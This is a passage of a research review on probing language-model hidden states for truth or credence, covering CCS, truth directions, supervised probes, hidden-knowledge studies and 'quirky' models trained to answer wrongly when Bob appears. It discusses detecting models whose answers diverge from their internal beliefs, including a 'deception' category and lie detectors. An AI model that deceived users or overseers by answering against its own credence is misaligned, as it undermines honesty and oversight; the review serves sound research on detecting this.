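Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models from 2019 to 2021, all much less capable than current ones. They used ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the topic of a text and answering questions about a passage. They compared CCS with choosing the answer each model gave the higher probability, after an adjustment that made the two possible answers come up equally often.

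CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. These averages exclude T0, a model trained on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for the models' answers. A supervised probe reached 83.7%, so the hidden states contained a lot of information about the right answers that CCS missed.

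Two further results suggested that CCS was finding something more general than the answer to one task. When Burns and colleagues fitted a probe to Amazon product reviews and applied it to the other datasets, its accuracy averaged 71.8%. They also gave DeBERTa a prompt that made its outputs uninformative. CCS was still 93.7% accurate on the Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

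In the experiment most relevant to output preferences, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models answer wrongly. They started the prompt with a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping that a model would imitate them even if it "knew" better. Most of the models were little affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

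This looks like a case in which the model's answers changed and its credences did not, but the prefix may have confused the model rather than given it a preference for false answers. Burns and colleagues point out that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. The prefix may have been confusing because it was unlike the text that usually preceded such questions. UnifiedQA's most likely next words after the prefix included many numbers and other words unrelated to the question.

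The result also depended on where the researchers read the hidden states. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The 83.8% came from the encoder. In the decoder, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as answer accuracy. The experiment supports reading hidden states far from the output, but it does not show what the encoder probe was measuring.

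### Why the loss does not identify knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss fits any yes/no property of the questions as well as it fits truth. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1. The rule might be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h. Substituting these scores into the loss gives

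- consistency term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence term: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's final estimate for each question is h. A probe that tracks the number of letters therefore has a loss at least as low as one that tracks truth.

A second theorem covers probes whose scores are not exactly 0 or 1. It uses a corrected version of the loss because the original favours low scores. For example, if a probe gives every text the same score, the original loss is smallest when that score is 0.4 rather than 0.5. In the corrected version, the confidence term is the square of the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋.

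Any probe can be changed to give any desired set of yes/no answers without changing its loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces each score in the pair with 1 minus that score. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 before and after, because the sum of the scores is 0.1 away from 1 in both cases. The corrected confidence term also stays at 0.01, because the smallest of the two scores and their complements is still 0.1.

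Suppose a probe reads a model's credences perfectly. If we changed its scores only on questions where the user hopes for a particular answer, so that it always predicted that answer, its loss would stay the same. The loss therefore can't be used to distinguish a probe that reads credence from one that reads a preference for pleasing the user.

Both theorems concern which probes exist, not which ones training finds. A linear probe can use only what the hidden states represent linearly, and they won't represent most arbitrary rules about questions that way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that which feature a probe finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. They expect it to find the most prominent suitable feature, which could be knowledge, although the loss doesn't guarantee that.

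### Probes that found a word or an opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see which features CCS finds in practice. They used three models and fitted each probe from 50 random starting points. They also compared CCS with two simpler unsupervised methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

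In the first experiment, Chinchilla-70B processed each film review twice, once followed by the label "positive" and once by "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Without these words, all three methods distinguished positive from negative reviews well. With them, accuracy fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

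Both texts in a pair ended in the same word, so a probe that responded only to that word would have given them the same score and failed the consistency test. A probe that used the word could pass only by combining it with the label, for example by giving a high score to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". The experiment shows that such combinations can be prominent in hidden states even when they are meaningless.

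The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative." The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's stated opinion and were poor at predicting the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, and the effect was clear in that model only when the prompt stated her opinion several times.

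This is directly relevant to output preferences, because a model may have learned to agree with users' stated opinions. However, the probes may not have represented Alice's opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues note that their results would look the same if the probes had detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the label.

In the third experiment, Alice's answer was not in the prompt. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. According to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company" even when it is the right answer. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give. The same probes did well on other topics, so they had not failed in general.

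In the prompt, Alice gives the wrong answer to avoid a word she dislikes, not because she mistakes the company for something else. Almost half of the probes therefore tracked a character's output preference instead of the fact, although Farquhar and colleagues describe this as finding Alice's implicit opinion.

The result was less general than the first two. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies, and the effect did not appear in the other two models. T5-FLAN-XXL did well with and without the anti-capitalist examples, while T5-11B did poorly on topics other than companies either way.

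A fourth experiment, with no deliberate distraction, tested probes on Chinchilla-70B using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. But the instructions may have made the model actively evaluate whether the text was true, which Burns and colleagues had said their method requires.

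The consistency term also seems to contribute little. PCA ignores it, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Burns and colleagues' original experiments, PCA on the differences between the hidden states in each pair was right 70.1% of the time, nearly as often as CCS at 71.2%. So most of the success seems to come from constructing pairs in which truth is the main remaining difference. This often worked on the ordinary prompts, but without labels, a researcher who gets a clean separation cannot tell whether it reflects truth or some other prominent difference.

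### Negated sentences

A supervised probe can make a similar mistake if truth and some other property coincide in its labelled data. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small nonlinear neural networks, each with three hidden layers, to predict from hidden states whether statements were true. The 6,084 statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. To check whether the probes generalised across subjects, Azaria and Mitchell trained them on five subjects and tested them on the sixth.

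*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and reported the fall in accuracy on negated sentences described earlier. The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers of the model.

| Test statements | Original statements | Negated, with no negations in the fitting data | Negated, with negations from the other subject in the fitting data |
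|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy. The probes' accuracy of 37% to 41% means that they often scored a negated sentence as if the "not" were absent. A probe that always did this would be right on a negated sentence only when it was wrong on the original, or about 18% of the time for the scientific facts. The probes' accuracy was between that and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the fitting data but not elsewhere.

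In the last column, the fitting data included the original versions of the test statements as well as negations from the other subject, and the probes still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS failed to generalise on LLaMA 30b, although it should have an advantage here because it requires opposite answers to have opposite scores. Farquhar and colleagues summarise this finding by saying that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

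Later work suggests that better data can solve much of the problem with negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) summarises part of the explanation from this line of research: hidden states represent truth separately from whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe fitted only to affirmative sentences can confuse the two. But the *Truth is Universal* classifier is supervised, so its accuracy shows that it tracks the labels and doesn't establish that it tracks the model's credences.

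Levinstein and Herrmann also object on conceptual grounds that consistency cannot distinguish truth from other properties that are just as consistent. Better handling of negation does not answer this objection. For example, if most people believe that the earth orbits the sun, then most people do not believe that it doesn't. A probe for what people widely believe can therefore give a statement and its negation opposite scores, just as a probe for truth would. A model trained to predict human writing would benefit from representing both properties, and they differ on popular misconceptions, where the difference matters most.

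### Adding more constraints

One reply is that checking a statement against its negation is too weak a test. Credences should also be consistent across combinations of claims, and fewer features may pass a test that requires this. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) shows how to construct such a test.

They call a set of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. To measure how incoherent a set of scores is, they calculate its distance from the closest coherent set. If the distance for each claim is twice the squared difference, then for a statement and its negation this measure equals the consistency term of CCS. In the earlier example, the scores were 0.9 and 0.2. The closest coherent scores are 0.85 and 0.15, each 0.05 away, so the incoherence is 2(0.05)² + 2(0.05)² = 0.01, as before. The corrected score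 of 0.85 is also CCS's final estimate.

This measure has the advantage of applying to any number of related claims. For claims about tomorrow's weather, for example, the probability of "warm" plus the probability of "rainy", minus the probability of "warm and rainy", should equal the probability of "warm or rainy". Hess and Levine propose fitting probes at several layers at once, using several rewordings of each claim, and minimising the incoherence of all the scores together. They suggest that a model's beliefs, if it has any, arise from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict, and that each probe might pick up one of them. If the combined scores were nearly coherent, one might say that the model has beliefs about those claims.

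Hess and Levine's measure rules out some features that pass the CCS test. Suppose Ann expects a warm, rainy day, Ben a warm, dry one, and Cara a cold, rainy one. The table shows the scores that several probes would give. The last row assumes that the model has credences of its own.

| What the probe reads | Warm | Rainy | Warm and rainy | Warm or rainy | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether most of the three agree | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
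| Share of the three who agree | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| The same shares with the direction reversed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Whether Ann agrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The model's credence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |

A majority can believe that it will be warm and that it will be rainy without believing that it will be both, so a probe for majority opinion is incoherent. The measure also determines the sign, because reversing the scores makes "warm and rainy" more likely than "warm". But the share of people who believe a claim is coherent, since an average of coherent opinions is coherent. These shares are the closest coherent scores to the majority's verdicts, so correcting a probe for majority opinion would turn it into a probe for average opinion. Ann's opinion and the model's credence are also coherent.

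Hess and Levine also mention a theorem that gives a reason to prefer coherent forecasts. For any incoherent forecast and any proper scoring rule, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. Suppose a forecast assigns 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation. With squared-error penalties, changing these to 0.85 and 0.15 lowers the total penalty by 0.005 whether the statement is true or false. Coherence therefore improves a set of scores as forecasts, but it does not make them the model's credences.

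Their proposal does have one advantage for measuring credence, because they recognise that a belief can be both coherent and uncertain, as when every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. But they keep a separate term that rewards decisive scores, so the problem with the confidence term in CCS may remain.

Another reply, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), focuses on the distractions. It points out that normalisation in CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and that the method then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent difference. Cluster normalisation subtracts a separate average for each cluster of similar hidden states. If "Banana" and "Shed" texts formed separate clusters, this would remove the distraction, because the combination of word and label is the same for every "Yes" text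 within a cluster, while truth still varies. It would help when an unwanted feature divides the texts into recognisable groups, but the clustering has to find those groups, and the most prominent feature left may still not be credence.

Sadiekh and colleagues instead test whether a CCS probe treats opposite statements consistently. They fitted probes to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They scored each statement once with "Yes" added and once with "No" added, giving four scores per pair. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If the "Yes" scores are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" scores are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77, which indicates that the probe favors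 "Yes" for both statements.

In some pairs, the second statement was the first with "not" added. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", some models' scores got worse, so the probes on those models were responding to the negation itself. This is a useful check for the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

The contradiction index is less useful for measuring credence because it treats uncertainty as contradiction. If a model had a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.4 in its exact negation, those credences would be coherent, but a perfect probe would still give an index of 0.48. Sadiekh and colleagues say that CCS scores are not probabilities in the classical sense.

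Using safe and harmful statements causes a further difficulty, because developers train models to endorse the safe ones and reject the harmful ones. A probe that separates the two may therefore be detecting credence, harmfulness or a learned preference for safe answers. Sadiekh and colleagues found more stable results in models trained to follow instructions. This could be because the probe detects such a preference, or because training made the models' beliefs more consistent.

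None of these changes to the method isolates credence. Supervised probes have not solved this problem either. Cooney (2026) tested hidden-state and output-based methods in *Did you lie?* and concluded that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

Burns has instead suggested accepting that several features will pass any consistency test. If there are only a few, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there are probably many, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own.

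Even with a short list of directions, researchers would need a way to choose among them. To distinguish a direction that tracks the model's credences from one that tracks Alice's opinions, they would have to find questions on which the two differ and already know what the model believes about those questions, which a method without labels cannot establish.

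## Supervised probes compared with the outputs of ordinary models

Truth labels let researchers choose, from the many directions that pass a consistency test, the one that best predicts the labels. They can then check whether that direction predicts the truth better than the model's own answers do. If it does, the model may have true beliefs that its output preferences keep out of its answers. A probe can also outperform the model's answers for other reasons, and these seem to explain most of the difference in ordinary models, which nobody has trained or told to answer falsely.

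### The case for a general truth direction

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported that probes failed on negated sentences, but this left it unclear whether language models lacked a general representation of truth or the probes had been fitted to poor data. To address this, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on short, unambiguous statements that the models were very likely to get right. Each dataset used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". One dataset gave English translations of Spanish words. Further datasets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

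Marks and Tegmark first looked for the hidden states that the models used to judge a statement. They gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with its counterpart from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the verdict moved towards TRUE. Three groups of states mattered, located over the city's name, just before the verdict, and over the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the third group as summarising whether the statement was true, and fitted their probes to it.

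Their preferred probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the result as the truth direction. This can differ from the direction that ordinary fitting finds. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (t + f, f), where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and f is a feature unrelated to truth, such as sentence length. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), because f averages out, and this is how the state changes when a false statement becomes true. The classifier that best predicts the labels has weights (1, −1), which cancel f and recover t. But adding (1, −1) to a hidden state lowers f by 1 as well as raising t by 2.

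Probes fitted to one kind of statement often worked on another. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, and in the two larger models these probes were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. This was true for all three fitting methods: difference in means, logistic regression (the usual supervised method) and CCS.

The obvious alternative explanation was that the truth probes detected probable text, since a model trained to predict text has to track which words are likely. Truth and probability diverge in negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability in that model was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. Probes fitted to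 distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like these, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

Marks and Tegmark also compared the probes with the models' outputs. They showed each model a few examples, asked for a verdict, and set the cutoff so that half the statements counted as true. This prompting method did badly even though the facts were easy.

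Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models used the truth directions by adding them to hidden states at the end of false translations, or subtracting them at the end of true ones, and measuring how much the verdict changed. They expressed the effect as a share of the original gap between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, a gap of 1.6. An intervention that raises the average for false statements to 0.56 shifts it by 1.36, so the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85.

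| Data used to fit the probe | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
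| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three kinds of truth probe classified the translations about equally well but had very different effects on the verdict in the 13-billion-parameter model (13B). A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

These interventions are fairly good evidence that the model uses the direction the probes found. Marks and Tegmark fitted the probes to statements with no request for a verdict, so the direction is unlikely to be only a plan to write TRUE. However, they measured only the verdict. They did not check whether a model that now accepted "fruta" as the word for "goat" would also translate a menu differently, as it should if the intervention had changed its credence and not just its leaning towards TRUE.

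The last row of the table gives a further reason for caution, because a direction for likely text changed many verdicts even though it classified truth poorly. The close correlation between truth and probability in the translations (0.95) may explain this, but Marks and Tegmark list the effect among the questions they could not answer. They also acknowledge that tests on uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

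### Truth directions in 2026

Later work has supported the transfer results and narrowed the conditions under which they hold. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted classifiers to short sequences of characters and words from the statements, to test how much of a probe's accuracy the wording could explain without any language model. These classifiers were near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but they were 97% to 99% accurate on the number comparisons, because the wording of the numbers reveals the answer. The accuracy of a probe fitted and tested on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence of anything inside the model, and transfer to a different kind of statement is much better evidence.

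| Fitted on | Tested on | Accuracy from wording alone | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

A probe can't classify claims about what Spanish words mean by tracking which number words tend to appear in true comparisons, so the probes must rely on something the model computes. This might not be the model's credence, since a probe that detects whether a claim is commonly believed could pass the same test.

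Whether a probe generalises to negated statements depends heavily on the layer it is fitted to. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true city statements was the reverse of the direction for negated ones. The two were at right angles in later layers and eventually aligned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the effect on probes across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to affirmative city statements almost perfectly ranked new true ones above false ones. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, but this reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

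An early-layer probe may be detecting that Paris and France go together, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, while one that keeps its meaning explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. *Truth is Universal* examined only layer 12, so the two-dimensional picture of truth and negation it reported seems to describe one stage of the model's processing.

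Truth became readable in even later layers for arithmetic and for statements that require counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. Telling the model to assess correctness also changed the truth directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks. A researcher who wants the model's credence on a question with no known answer therefore has to choose a layer and a prompt but can't check those choices on that question.

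Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why truth directions exist. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed. They report a matching pattern in pretrained language models. On this account, a truth direction helps a model identify what kind of text it is processing, which may or may not involve the same credence that guides the model's own advice.

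### Why probes and outputs disagree

Marks and Tegmark chose facts the models were very likely to know. On harder questions, researchers had often found probes more accurate than outputs, and some took this as a sign that the model was withholding knowledge. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation by comparing probes and outputs question by question.

They queried a model by putting a question to it and recording the probability it gave to the right answer. They also fitted a linear probe to hidden states from true and false examples, and recorded the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. Plotting one probability against the other puts questions on which the methods agree along the diagonal. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

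- Confabulation, in which either the output or the probe is uncertain while the other is confident.
- Deception, in which the probe is confident and right while the output is confident and wrong.
- Heterogeneity, in which the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

"Deception" is only a label for a region of the plot. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the paper, put the word in quotation marks in a December 2023 talk on the results. His example was a model that answers about 70% of questions correctly while a probe gets 75%. These totals could arise if the probe were right and the model wrong on 15% of the questions, and the reverse were true on another 10%, so the gap doesn't show that the model hides the truth on 5% of them.

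Liu and colleagues plot and describe the share of each kind of disagreement without giving exact figures. Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for most of the disagreement across the models and datasets, and there was no notable cluster of deception. The plots were also roughly symmetric about the diagonal. If the models had been systematically withholding what they knew, the questions should have clustered in the corner where the probe was right and the output wrong.

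A probe can be much more accurate than a model's output even if the model never deceives. The table gives invented probabilities that six statements are true, with 0.5 as the cutoff for calling a statement true.

| Statement | Actually true? | Output | Probe | Output correct? | Probe correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | 0.46 | 0.58 | No | Yes |
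| D | Yes | 0.44 | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| E | No | 0.41 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| F | No | 0.56 | 0.62 | No | No |

The probe classifies five of the six statements correctly, and the output classifies three. The whole difference comes from C and D, where both methods give scores close to their cutoffs. Both rank the statements in the same order, so each has an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78. Lowering the output's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.43 would raise its total to five.

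Casper attributed most of the probes' real advantage to this kind of calibration. A probe learns from many labelled examples of the task, while the model gets none, so the probe's probabilities are better calibrated. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on the labelled examples before querying it, the model beat the probe except on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Most of the probe's advantage therefore depended on having labels the model had not seen.

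Combining the output with the probe improved accuracy further. This counts against the view that the probe measures what the model believes and the output only distorts it. If the probe captured everything the model believed about a question, the output should have added no information about the truth.

However, poor calibration and an output preference are compatible explanations. In the table, the output's probabilities for C and D are a little too low, as they would be if the model leaned mildly towards "false". Fitting a probe to labels, or training the model on them, would correct such a leaning along with any other error in the general level of the probabilities. The comparison therefore shows that the labels caused the improvement, but not which error they corrected. The evidence counts mainly against a preference strong enough to make a model confidently deny claims in which it has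 a high credence.

### Ranking the answers to one question

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests for hidden knowledge by collecting correct and incorrect answers to each question and scoring every answer. The model's knowledge of a question, K, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states gives an average K more than a set margin above that of every score computed from its output probabilities. K depends only on the order of the scores among answers to a single question, so, like AUROC, it does not measure calibration.

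"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if the model had not produced it, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. The output-based scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe.

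The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, it exceeded the best output-based score by 40%, equivalent to a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output-based score, and in Llama it came much closer to the probe than the other two scores did. The amount of knowledge that appears hidden therefore depends partly on how well researchers question the model.

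One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The scores come from Gemma.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
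| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe cannot have learned who makes this bus from its labels, because Gekhman and colleagues fitted it to 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test set. That information had to come from the model, but the probe could still have learned from the labels how to extract it. The definition requires a comparison with every possible output-based score, whereas the study tried three, none of which was fitted to labelled examples. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that using labels could make a difference, although here they would have to improve the ranking of the answers, since better calibration alone would not help.

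Another worry is that the probe may have learned to detect answers that the model was likely to give, because the correct examples in the fitting data were the model's own top answers and the incorrect ones were sampled with extra randomness. This is unlikely, because in 9% of questions the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A probe that detected likely answers would have ranked these correct answers near the bottom.

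Gekhman and colleagues say that in such cases the model knows the answer perfectly, by which they mean that K equals 1. But K can equal 1 even if the model's credence in every candidate answer is below 0.5. The probe's score for "Volvo", a correct answer, is 0.080, and no answer to the question scores above 0.5. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

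### Correct answers that the model rejects

A probe fitted to correctness labels may not track correctness when the model is confidently wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, observes that a model's judgement of its own answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so the two are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. Lu looked for cases where they conflict.

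Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each maths problem and each question about film actors eight times. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, chose one right and one wrong answer to each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct. The two answers stayed in the sample only if the model was fairly sure about both, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 each time. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before the question about its correctness.

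Lu then used the difference in means between right and wrong answers in one subject as a probe and applied it to the conflict cases in the other. A probe for correctness should rank right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the wrong but endorsed answer was more likely to score higher, with a probability between 0.57 and 0.87, even though Lu had not used the model's judgements to fit the probes.

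Marks and Tegmark's method removes other features only if they are unrelated to truth, and a model's judgement of its own answers is closely related to it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for those it rejects. If the model endorses 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the average states are (1, 1.2) for right answers and (−1, −0.4) for wrong ones, and their difference is (2, 1.6). This direction gives a right but rejected answer a score of 2 × 1 − 1.6 × 2 = −1.2, and a wrong but endorsed answer a score of +1.2. With a cutoff of zero, the probe would label every endorsed answer right and every rejected answer wrong, yet it would still be 70% accurate on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

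In this example, a probe fitted by regression could give the second entry no weight and get every answer right. Lu's directions are all differences between averages, and Lu did not assess nonlinear probes or probes adapted to the task, so the result does not cover every correctness probe. It also does not show how common the conflict cases are.

Lu also separated the two influences by computing one direction for self-judgement, averaged over right and wrong answers, and one for correctness, averaged over endorsed and rejected answers. On conflict cases in the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The difference remained after adjusting for answer length and probability, and Lu found similar results on two multiple-choice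 tests not used for fitting.

This is a problem for detecting errors but more encouraging for measuring credence, because a credence probe should follow the model even when the model is wrong. But the self-judgement in this study is itself an answer to a yes/no question. A model that tends to stand by what it has said would endorse wrong answers without having a high credence in them, and Lu accepts that the direction may reflect endorsement or commitment as well as monitoring of correctness.

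### Reading a gap as a preference

Inferring a utility from a credence and a choice gives absurd results for these gaps. Gemma favoured "BMW" over "Volvo Buses" although the probe scored them 0.024 and 0.465 respectively. If those scores were credences, and a wrong answer of either kind were equally bad, Gemma would have to value being right about BMW at least 19 times as much as being right about Volvo Buses. Nothing in its training suggests such a preference. A much more plausible explanation is that Gemma associates the name "B58" with BMW and is poor at producing the answer it can recognise. Gekhman and colleagues compare this kind of failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

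The probability of generating an answer is also a poor measure of credence because a claim can have many wordings. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct, but the model divides its probability between them. P(True) avoids this problem and was consistently closer to the probe, which suggests that some of the gap comes from which output is measured.

An output preference should pull answers towards whatever the model favours, even when its credence is high, and the pull should weaken when the incentive is removed. None of these studies varied the model's incentive to give a wrong answer. Their results fit a mixture of poor readouts and the help probes get from training labels, with perhaps some mild leanings that recalibration would hide. They don't show how much of a gap between probe and output comes from preference.

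## Models made to answer against a known fact

Researchers can also train or instruct a model to deny, in one setting, a fact that it can get right. They then fit a probe in another setting, where the model answers truthfully. When only the incentive to deny the fact changes, the probe's score should stay the same if it tracks the model's credence, but change with the answer if it tracks what the model is about to say.

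On easy facts, the model's credence should be close to 0 or 1. These experiments can therefore test whether a probe's reading stays the same when the model's output preference changes, but not whether the probe can distinguish a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.95.

### Models that err when Bob appears

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 45 + 32 = 77 and accepts 45 + 32 = 87.

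The researchers fitted probes only on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. They measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

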